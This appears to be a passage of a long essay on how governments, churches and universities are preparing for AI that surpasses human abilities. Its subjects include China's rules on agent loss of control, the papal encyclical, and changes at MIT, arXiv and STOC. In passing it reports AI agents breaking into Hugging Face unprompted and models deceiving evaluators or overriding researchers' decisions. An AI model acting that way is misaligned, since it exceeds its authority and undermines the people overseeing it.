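On 3 November, two weeks before the essay, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* links the announcement to rising worldwide concern about AI safety. One official said that developers and operators should disclose risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, and that regulators would set up "sandboxes", trial zones with looser rules, to leave more room for mistakes (SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*). The agency gave no date for the law. The promise was new mainly because it came from the planning agency, as the foreign ministry's senior AI official had already told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on such legislation.

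The binding rules in force in China mostly address problems other than AI that surpasses human abilities. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, training data and users' rights, and many must pass a security assessment. Models that a company develops without offering them to the public are exempt, a gap similar to the one in European law.

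China's closest thing to a rule on loss of control is a set of guidelines for AI agents, which the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions no penalties, but they may follow, because officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

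| Measure | Where it touches loss of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Not directly | Binding for public services |
| Safety frameworks, 2024–2026 | In increasingly concrete terms | Guidance |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Official policy, without known penalties |
| National standard for agents | Probably, given the guidelines | In drafting |
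| Comprehensive AI law | Unknown | Promised, without a date |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | A possible threat to human survival | Opinion in a Party journal |

The Chinese government can act quickly. On 16 October the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better risk assessment and for holding the "bottom line" of AI safety, though most of what it said about AI was about using the technology. The same day, the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, and required exporters to register immediately, before the consultation had closed (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*). The ministry argued that hostile groups could use the technologies against critical infrastructure. Like the American export controls, the restrictions do not address whether developers can control their own models.

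Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing what the framework warns about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now expect AI of roughly human ability but have not thought much about what lies beyond it. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks Americans talk about. If other executives agree, they will want safeguards only after their models have become dangerous. DeepSeek is a partial exception because its chief executive co-signed a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

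### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could settle between themselves much of what 91 countries could not. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to open a channel for exchanging views on AI and communicating when something goes wrong. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is hard to tell whether the two governments have an actual plan for guardrails.

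An accident would quickly test the channel. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change the Chinese government's mind about releasing open-weight models. Judging by how officials handled COVID-19, she expects they would keep what had happened from other countries.

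## The Catholic Church and other religious bodies

Religious bodies exert their influence on AI through teaching, since they cannot license or inspect AI models. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and its pope since May 2025 has treated AI as one of the main subjects of his papacy. Few institutions are better placed to get people thinking about AI that surpasses human abilities, a prospect most people have barely considered.

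Robert Prevost took the name Leo XIV, which recalls Leo XIII, the pope who responded to industrial capitalism in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical, or long open letter setting out Church teaching. Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* argues that Leo XIV deliberately led people to expect an equally important document about AI. He signed his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it ten days later.

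An encyclical can change policy, but it can take many years. Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* notes that Justice H. B. Higgins drew on *Rerum Novarum* when setting out the principles of a fair living wage in Australia. He did so in 1907, sixteen years after Leo XIII wrote the encyclical. With the same delay, *Magnifica Humanitas* would reach the courts in 2042, long after the heads of the AI companies expect to have built superhuman systems.

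### What the Vatican had already written about AGI

Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, had already approved a note on AI and human intelligence, which the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova*, as the note is titled, says that many researchers hope to build AGI and that some people think it could become superintelligence, while others fear that such possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could one day eclipse the human person.

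Most of the note's argument concerns whether a machine could be intelligent in the human sense at all. It runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul. It grows through physical experience, relationships and a moral life.
2. It includes reason, which works from step to step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, treated them as two ways in which one intelligence operates.
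3. AI researchers judge intelligence by performance. In Turing's famous test, for example, a machine passes if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's.
4. Performance alone shows nothing about the rest. Even if a future AGI seemed truly intelligent, its intelligence would still be merely "functional".

Andrea Tornielli (2025), writing in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, drew the conclusion that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for a tool that performs tasks and cannot think. (Trump later objected to the other half of the name.)

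A philosopher could dispute several of these steps, but the last one matters most here because it means that no future ability would count as evidence against the Church's position. For the same reason, the position has little bearing on how dangerous AI could be. People who warn about loss of control are worried about what a system can do, and a machine that can plan, persuade and break into computers better than its makers may escape their control whether or not it has an intellect in Aquinas's sense.

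*Antiqua et Nova* does discuss that danger, in its section on war. It argues that machines that can kill with precision are a small step from machines capable of destruction on a large scale. It reports that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk", since the technology might act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and it says this "demands serious attention". But the next paragraph calls misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern", because AI, like any tool, extends human power.

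That ranking was defensible in January 2025, and most Americans still shared it in the autumn of 2026. But the comparison with a tool overlooks cases where AI acts without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The note's demands do not cover such cases either. The firmest demand, repeated from Francis, is a ban on weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention.

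In its passages on work, the document warns that as AI grows more powerful, human labour may lose its economic value altogether, and it insists that people's worth does not depend on what they produce. It also says that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work, whereas AI companies hope to automate most of it.

### Babel and Jerusalem

*Magnifica Humanitas* has more authority than the earlier note. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* says that two departments produced the note, whereas the new document carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. The new document is also far more ambitious. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* puts its length at nearly 43,000 words and calls it "sprawling". Leo uses AI as an occasion to survey Catholic social doctrine as a whole, and he also discusses war, digital technology in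 general and the distribution of wealth.

Leo organises much of this around two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches heaven and to make a name for themselves, until God confuses their language and scatters them. Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court, goes home to Jerusalem, finds its walls in ruins and has the inhabitants rebuild them, each group taking its own stretch. Leo uses the contrast to ask who is building AI, for whose benefit and with whose participation, and nearly everything he says about power follows from it. But the building materials don't act by themselves in either story, so the comparison suits a technology that people use well or badly and has no obvious place for one that might pursue goals of its own.

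The encyclical's most direct comment on society's response is in its sixth paragraph. Leo writes that while some people compete to own the future of technology and others study it, most are "watching and waiting, observing from afar and merely hoping for the best". Opus Dei's *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical* (2026) uses this passage to introduce the encyclical. Leo's description fits the American polls well, in which many people were uneasy about AI but few ranked it among their most important issues. When Leo presented the encyclical, he asked his listeners for a commitment to "stay awake", according to Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

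In paragraphs 97 to 99, Leo grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computation, but he denies that it has intelligence like ours, because it has no body and does not grow inwardly through experience. He also rejects the idea that an AI system could be a person. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the status of digital minds among the questions that institutions should prepare for, and the Church already has an answer to this one. Because it reached that answer from doctrine, evidence about how future systems behave would be unlikely to change it.

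Leo's practical demands begin at paragraph 106, where he calls for laws, oversight and, at times, slower development. He asked for slower development almost four months before Amodei and Altman endorsed a slowdown. In paragraph 110 he asks the world to "disarm" AI. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, explains in its commentary that he means states and companies should give up the pursuit of domination. He criticises the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and wants countries to agree on a shared framework to curb it.

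These demands would still matter if superhuman AI arrived. A slower pace would give everyone more time, and a framework that restrained the race between the United States and China would remove the main reason companies give for not slowing down alone. However, Leo could have made the same demands about today's products, and most of his reasons concern those products.

Leo's treatment of work has the same limits. He warns that AI could do harm by eliminating jobs, and recommends retraining, new forms of taxation and a wider sharing of wealth. Retraining helps a translator who can become a nurse or a teacher. It would help much less if machines learned to do most jobs better than people, because the translator would have few safer occupations to move into. Taxation would then matter far more, but Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes Leo for giving no specifics about it.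 According to the same article, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke more clearly at the launch than the pope did about the need to redistribute wealth worldwide.

Leo maintains the Vatican's longstanding position on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and even his critics at Transformer praise those passages. He also discusses transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from their biological limits. *Antiqua et Nova* had already objected that this hope treats the body as an obstacle, whereas the Church considers it part of the person. Transhumanists and AI researchers move in overlapping social circles, and some of them expect superintelligence to deliver the longer lives and enhanced minds they want. But this critique of transhumanism does not address the possibility that machines will surpass humanity before enhanced people do.

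### What the encyclical leaves out

Leo does not discuss AGI or superintelligence in the encyclical. He also does not address the warning that people could lose control of AI, or that it could cause human extinction. He comes closest when he acknowledges that machines often calculate faster and better than we do. *Antiqua et Nova* had briefly covered both subjects, and his own advisers knew them well, so he can hardly have overlooked them.

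The fullest criticism came from Transformer, a publication about AI and its politics, which called the encyclical "woefully dated" and compared it to a 2022 paper on AI ethics, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and data ownership. The article concedes that these problems are real and that Leo's proposals for many of them are sensible, but says he does not consider that AI companies may be building something closer to a new species than to a tool. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted Leo to say what people should do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet. One reader commented that the head of an AI company would much rather be lectured about water consumption than face a demand for independent evaluation before every release.

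Other critics found the document weak even on subjects the Church knows well. According to UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026), Catholic tradition has much to teach about how the human mind grasps the essence of things, but Leo touches on this too briefly to affect the debate over whether AI could be conscious. The article also describes him as politer about the rich than his predecessors. In 1931 Pius XI denounced a "despotic economic dictatorship", and Leo XIII had been nearly as blunt.

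Defenders of the encyclical can point out that Leo was writing for 1.4 billion people, most of whom will encounter AI as a boss, a teacher, a companion or a source of false news well before anyone encounters a superintelligence. Another commenter on the *Transformer* article replied that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that a pope who issued warnings many people found exaggerated might do more harm than good. That concern was reasonable in May, when Anthropic had not yet published its figures on automated research and the Hugging Face breach was two months away, especially since a pope can't easily revise an encyclical. Some defenders would go further and say that talk of superintelligence distracts from the power AI companies already have.

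The Social Science Research Council credits Leo with bringing a moral dimension to the debate and lending legitimacy to people who criticise how companies are developing AI. Bishop Robert Barron, an American whose videos have a large Catholic following, welcomed the encyclical but worried that people would remember it too narrowly. In *Pope Leo sees AI age clearly, warns must save souls*, Barron says that most people know two earlier encyclicals only for birth control and global warming, and that calling this one "the AI encyclical" would reduce it in the same way. On this view, it was not meant as a treatment of frontier AI, and its critics are judging it by the wrong standard.

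The defence is strongest on human worth. If machines came to outperform people at every kind of paid work but remained fully under control, societies that value people mainly for what they produce would be in serious trouble, even if they were rich. The Church has long taught that human dignity does not rest on what people produce, and it passes this on through its schools, parishes and rituals. That is useful preparation for such a future, and few governments could supply it. Leo also addresses the concentration of power, the sharing of wealth and the blurring of fact and fiction, all of which MacAskill and Moorhouse count among the grand challenges.

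But this whole argument is about who should control the machines, and it assumes that somebody will stay in control. If the warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the companies themselves are even partly right, that assumption needed defending. Leo could have given it a page without adopting any forecast, much as *Antiqua et Nova* did. A bishop or teacher who relied on the encyclical alone would not learn that these warnings exist.

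### The Rome Call and the pope's advisers

The Vatican's best-known joint project on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which predates ChatGPT. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories promised to respect six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

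Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call in January 2023. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed in April 2024, and representatives of eleven world religions gathered in Hiroshima that July to endorse it. Few documents about AI have support from so many faiths. Its principles suit a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but none refers to systems more capable than their makers. Companies that sign face no audits or penalties. The Call has probably been most useful for building relationships, since religious leaders who had never dealt with technology companies now have contacts there.

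People close to the Vatican have gone much further than its official texts. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, has written that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". Transformer quoted this line and called Leo's language soft by comparison. In September 2025, during a Vatican-backed meeting on human fraternity, Benanti, Hinton, Bengio and others issued an appeal that named loss of control among the harms AI designers should prevent. A month later Benanti signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

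The pope had access to such advice eight months before he signed the encyclical. His reasons for not using it are unknown. He may have doubted the forecasts, or decided that such a specific claim did not belong in a text meant to last for a century.

### Protestant churches

Evangelicals in the United States addressed AI that surpasses human abilities earlier than the Vatican did. In April 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. In its final article, the signatories say they expect future AI to far surpass many human abilities but do not fear this, because nothing people make can defeat God's plan or replace human beings as the bearers of God's image.

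Belief in providence doesn't have to make the warnings seem less urgent, though it could. Christians who believe that God's plan will prevail also believe that God has allowed plagues and world wars, and most of them support vaccines and treaties. The 2019 article offers reassurance about the final outcome of history but leaves open how bad the next twenty years could be and whether Christians should do something about it.

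The Convention's members passed their own resolution on AI and emerging technologies at their annual meeting in June 2023. They urged churches to help shape these technologies early rather than react to their effects later, and called on governments and industry to develop and regulate them with great care. Such resolutions express the delegates' opinion and do not bind any congregation. The same month, the central committee of the World Council of Churches, which brings together some 350 Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, adopted a statement on the unregulated development of AI and asked governments to regulate it.

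The clearest religious statement on superhuman AI came from Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors who had advised Trump. In May 2025 they wrote him an open letter that supported AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. They spoke for themselves, but white evangelicals are among the president's most loyal voters, so a warning from their leaders was harder to dismiss as the work of his opponents. The letter does not seem to have persuaded him, given his "hoax" remark sixteen months later.

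In May 2026, Wilson (2026) reviewed Leo's encyclical for the British magazine *Premier Christianity* as a document about human dignity and the abuse of power. On 17 September, after an exchange between two AI experts on social media led to headlines about the end of the human race, the magazine ran an article by Chris Goswami on superintelligence. He argued that the Church must take the warnings seriously without forgetting its hope in Jesus.

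### Other faiths

Judaism, Islam and Buddhism have no equivalent of a pope, so the lack of an official position on superintelligence is weaker evidence of their views than it would be for the Catholic Church. Their scholars have mostly asked how existing religious law applies to machines.

Some of that work is careful and looks far ahead. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism's Rabbinical Assembly approved a long legal opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. Nevins asked who is liable for what such machines do, whether they may make life-and-death decisions, whether a robot could fulfil a religious commandment, and whether an artificial agent could ever be treated as a person. The questions about liability and personhood would become much more pressing if AI agents began to run companies or government offices. Nevins did not set out to say whether anyone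 should build such agents.

Muslim authorities have paid particular attention to religious advice. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state body that issues fatwas (opinions on Islamic law), held an international conference in Cairo in August 2025 on training muftis in the age of AI. A believer who asks a chatbot for a ruling may get a confident answer without a scholar's involvement. This is a small example of a wider risk that people will defer to machines well before anyone has established that the machines are trustworthy. The training discussed at the conference is mainly a response to products already in use.

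The central leadership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints issued principles for the church's own use of AI in March 2024, under the headings of spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. They cover how employees and local leaders should use the tools. Any large employer might have adopted similar principles, except for those on spiritual connection.

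The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, a tiny Buddhist community in rural Vermont, has organised itself around the danger of superhuman AI. Larger religious bodies have rarely changed their own practice in response to it. The academy trains people in meditation and has invited AI researchers and developers to its retreats. Its founder, Soryu Forall, whom *The Atlantic* profiled in 2023, believes that AI could destroy humanity and hopes that serious spiritual training will help the people who build it do so more wisely. Nobody has shown that the training changes what developers do at work.

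### What reaches the congregation

The Vatican has tried to get *Magnifica Humanitas* into parishes. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* reports that the Vatican's department for human development prepared a kit to help people understand and study the text. It is unclear how many parishes have used it. Those that do will hear about work, truth, weapons and the power of a few companies, but they will discuss superintelligence only if a priest or parishioner raises it.

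Surveys of clergy and worshippers have mostly covered the use of chatbots in church life. The Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, reported in 2024 that 12% of American pastors were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43% saw advantages in using it to prepare and research them. Pew found in 2025 that about seven in ten Americans thought AI should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. These answers don't indicate whether pastors have preached about the possibility that AI will surpass human beings, or what their congregations thought.

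A pollster could ask clergy whether they have spoken about the subject in the past year, and ask worshippers whether they remember it. The answers would be useful because many congregations meet for an hour every week, and the Harvard event suggests that an hour of argument can sway people who are new to the subject, at least for an evening.

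## Schools and universities

Children spend far more time in classrooms than worshippers spend in church, and what they learn has to last. A pupil who started school in September 2026 will finish in about 2039, so anyone planning her education has to assume something about what machines will be able to do by then. AI has presented educators with three questions:

1. How should teachers handle coursework that a chatbot can do?
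2. How should schools and universities teach people to use AI?
3. What is education for if machines outperform graduates?

Educators would have to deal with coursework and AI skills even if AI never improved again. Superhuman AI makes the purpose of education a more pressing question than either, but educators have done the least about it.

### Coursework that a chatbot can do

Students have adopted AI faster than their teachers have accommodated it. The broadest evidence on universities comes from the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which collected 45,398 responses from students and teaching staff in 35 countries. FE News' *AI Readiness Can’t Be Taught in a Classroom Alone* counts 118 participating institutions. The Council is a membership body that advises universities on adopting AI, so it has some reason to treat low adoption as a failure.

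In the survey, 88% of students used AI for their studies. But 43% said none of their courses included AI, about as many said a few did, and 15% said many did. The Council's subtotals suggest that only about 10,900 students answered the question about courses.

These figures don't measure readiness for superhuman AI. A law lecturer who has students summarise cases with a chatbot may still assume that law firms will need her graduates, and may have thought about that much less than a colleague who bans chatbots.

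Most students (57%) said they lacked clear guidance about using AI in assessments. Among teaching staff, 19% had significantly changed how they taught, and 53% had made some adjustments but "nothing fundamental yet".

RAND, a research organisation, found that 54% of American students and 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI for school in 2025, while 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on it. In a Gallup survey of 2,232 American teachers that year, only 19% said their school had an AI policy. The surveys used different methods, but some schools probably have policies that their teachers don't know about.

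In a report dated 13 August 2026, a committee of staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that AI could give reasonable answers to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", according to Higher Ed Dive's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. The committee advised instructors not to rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes and can discriminate against non-native English speakers. It preferred handwritten work in class at the start of a project, followed by regular deadlines with feedback at each one.

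Harvard will limit the number of A grades from autumn 2027 because of concern about grade inflation. An MIT committee advised against a similar limit because making A grades scarcer would give students more reason to let AI do their work.

### Teaching people to use it

AI training has reached teachers before students. RAND found that 23% of American school districts had trained teachers on AI by the autumn of 2023 and 48% a year later. In spring 2025, 35% of district leaders said their districts trained students. The Digital Education Council found the same pattern in universities, where 64% of teaching staff had taken part in some AI training, compared with 24% of students. Nearly half of students did not know of any such training, and 29% thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them.

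Governments and international bodies have begun to define what students should learn about AI. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published a framework for students that covers a human-centred attitude, ethics, the techniques behind AI and the design of AI systems. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a draft framework that sorts the skills into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order promoting AI education in the United States, and schools in the city of Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since that autumn.

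Most of this teaching assumes that a person directs the AI and can catch its mistakes. When the Council asked students which AI skills they still wanted to develop, the most common answer, from 51%, was evaluating and fact-checking what AI produces. A history student can check a chatbot's account of the French Revolution against a book, but if a system understood the subject better than her professors, she could check its work only where she had some other way to test its claims.

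Other parts of AI literacy would stay useful for longer. People who know that a model can deceive its evaluators, or which companies control it, are better prepared to vote on AI policy. Schools could teach this as civics, without assuming that pupils will supervise AI at work.

### What a degree would be for

In the Council's survey, 43% of teaching staff rejected the idea that their material might be outdated by the time their students graduated, and 30% accepted it. Two-thirds expected AI to bring significant or transformative change to their role, but 53% did not see it as a threat to their job. Among students, 41% worried that AI would reduce job opportunities in their field before they graduated.

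In the United States and Canada, 58% of teaching staff did not expect their course material to become outdated, the highest share of any region surveyed. Staff there also use AI least, and the share who expect to use it in future teaching fell from 76% to 67% in a year. They may have good reasons to think that Shakespeare and calculus will keep their value, but a course can stay up to date and still lose much of its economic value if employers can use AI for the work it teaches.

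MIT's leaders set up a committee in January to study how people used AI and to propose a policy. The members decided that this was too narrow and that the faculty had to face deeper questions about the "structure, meaning, and value" of an MIT education, which some students were already asking. According to NDTV's *'Cognitive Surrender'*, 46% of the undergraduates surveyed used language models every day, 90% worried about relying on them too much, and more felt that AI made them replaceable than felt it made them more capable.

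The MIT committee recommended more human involvement in education, through oral exams, long projects, portfolios and more in-person work. Black Enterprise's *MIT Calls For Higher Ed Redesign As AI Reshapes Learning* (2026) reports that it also recommended technology-free periods, AI leaders in each department and a permanent committee on AI. MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), in *AI and education*, promised guidance and money for pilot projects, and endorsed the committee's aim of an education "of humans, by humans".

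Most of these changes would be worth making for the chatbots of 2026. One of the committee's eight principles, "Augmentation not automation", is sensible for a classroom but leaves open what MIT should do if employers choose automation. The committee's most valuable proposal for a future of superhuman AI is to let departments change their curriculum regularly, without a year of reviews by several committees. This would let a university respond to changes it had not predicted.

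David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, told Mounk in *David Deming on the Future of Universities in the Age of AI* that universities first offered scarce knowledge, which is why John Harvard's gift of 400 books mattered. Once books were common, universities offered experts who could interpret them. AI is now making expertise easy to get, so Deming thinks universities should concentrate on what people learn only in the company of others, including virtues such as fairness and integrity.

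*Public University Boards and Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that the humanities return to forming free and virtuous citizens while the sciences use AI as a tool for the common good. Boyd prefers to think of AI as a form of collaboration between people rather than as an alien mind. Like the pope's encyclical, this starting point leaves little room for a system that pursues its own goals.

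Deming's answer could still hold after superhuman AI arrives, because learning to be fair is valuable even if a machine is better at it. But it suits Harvard students better than a part-time accounting student who commutes to a public college and borrows to pay tuition, because she is there to get a better job and can find community elsewhere for less money.

### Theoretical computer science changes its rules

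Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have had to face AI that surpasses their abilities earlier than most academics, because AI now proves theorems that they could not. The organisers of the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. They feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly, a larger share of mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

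After what they called intense debate, the 99 members of the programme committee adopted new rules as "experiments":

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly.
- At least one author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, and the organisers expect them to disclose how.

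The organisers ask for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with a human author visible on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The organisers will not publish the videos.

STOC drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without limits. The conference's public list has 1,665. A limit of five papers per author does little to reduce the total when many more people submit one or two each. Watching every video would take between 550 and 830 hours, so the committee will probably use them mainly to check papers that already look suspicious.

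Other organisers have limited how many papers each author can submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. It allows 20 papers per author, but only one from an author who has never published at a major AI conference. The rule is easy to enforce, but it restricts talented newcomers as much as careless ones.

arXiv, the website where researchers in many fields post papers before journals review them, has the same problem on a larger scale. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris called a "stopgap" while the staff work out better practices and tools.

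arXiv's new cap on submissions was the latest of several restrictions. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies to whoever submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

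Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. Some of the increase may have come from STOC, which told authors in its call for papers to submit every paper to arXiv before the 2 November deadline.

### Stopgaps, or a different idea of scholarship

A group of theory professors has proposed that university departments, when hiring, consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *How Will We Judge?*). They also propose testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

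Under the proposal, a long list of papers from before July 2026 still counts as evidence of ability, but one from afterwards does not. This is because, as Lemire (2026) explains in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks. Universities have long used papers and theses to decide whom to promote, and these now show much less about the person whose name is on them.

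But limiting the number of papers isn't new. Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European hiring committees already ask for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a short selection. Fortnow wonders why it took AI to make his field put quality over quantity.

Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, thinks a half-hour conversation is enough to distinguish a candidate with a real vision from someone who mass-produces weak results, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. He adds that departments would then have to teach their students to speak about mathematics much better than they do now. But interviews could disadvantage candidates who are shy or working in a second language.

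| Measure | What it limits | Does it test understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's cap | Two papers a month per submitter | No |
| ICLR's limits | 20 papers per author, or one for newcomers | No |
| STOC's rules | Five papers per author | Partly, through a video in which nobody asks questions |
| The hiring statement | Three recent works per candidate | Yes, if departments adopt it |

The caps are a stopgap to protect reviewers' time, and organisers could drop them if AI became good enough at reviewing. The tests of understanding instead reflect a view of what scholars are for. At a Stanford symposium in the spring, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the right measure of a proof was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). The German mathematician Peter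 Scholze gave a similar reason for endorsing the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics. The blog post *End of Civilization News* quotes him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics".

If that is the goal, mathematicians would still have work to do after machines overtook them at proving theorems, because they would explain the machines' results to one another and decide which ones mattered. But AI may also become better at explaining. People kept playing chess after computers beat the world champion, but universities employ very few chess professors. University jobs in mathematics could also become rare, because the public pays for research partly to get the results.

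Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do "very shortly", and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where Tsimerman received the medal. Many expected AI to keep complementing their work, at least in the near future. Some accepted that it might surpass them at everything, but objected that solving problems was only one of their reasons for doing mathematics.

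In a talk to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put them all out of work. On this view, researchers should build skills that complement AI, such as taste and judgement. Someone who expects AI to replace researchers within a few years would do better to earn as much as possible before then, and Narayanan said many people in Silicon Valley had chosen to do so.

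Theoretical computer scientists are discussing the prospect of AI that surpasses human abilities. STOC added a day-long workshop called "Can AI do Theory?" to its 2026 conference and has scheduled an AI Day for 2027. Few other disciplines have had such a clear warning. Historians and sociologists have no proofs to check, as theorists do, so they can still tell themselves that AI writes poor papers.

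### Leaders or bystanders

Some critics think universities as a whole are failing to engage. In Future of Being Human's *Universities need to step up their AGI game*, Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University argues that they must choose whether to be leaders or bystanders in society's transition to advanced AI. He wants them to do more than improve their curriculum. Universities employ economists, lawyers, engineers and philosophers who don't work for AI companies, and governments will need such people to judge what the companies tell them.

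John Moravec, who runs a consultancy called Education Futures, is more worried about teaching. His white paper, Education Futures' *Unprepared*, came out on 3 September 2026. The argument about AGI goes as follows:

1. To prepare people for jobs, an institution forecasts what employers will need, designs a course, gets it approved, teaches it, examines the students and awards a qualification.
2. This takes years, and a degree alone often takes four.
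3. AGI could reorganise work faster than that, using abilities that did not exist when the institution approved the course.
4. Graduates may then find that the occupation they trained for has changed beyond recognition, however well their teachers chose the skills.

Moravec thinks the usual remedies, such as retraining, AI literacy and short courses, could make matters worse. They require people to keep adapting to systems that others control, which he calls "preparation without power". He wants schools and public bodies to gain the ability to govern, limit and abandon the technology they use. He also wants students to learn to frame problems, exercise judgement and create value when established roles disappear.

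The argument about timing is sound if AGI arrives soon. It also applies to MIT's proposed fast reviews, since a student who enrols this year can't start again whenever the curriculum changes. The advice to students is weaker. Framing problems and exercising judgement are useful now because AI is still worse at them than people are, as Anthropic found in June when its models tried to improve on researchers' good decisions. Moravec gives no strong reason to expect people to stay ahead. His firm also sells consulting and workshops, so he has an interest in alarming his clients, though that doesn't make him wrong.

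### The case for refusing AI in teaching

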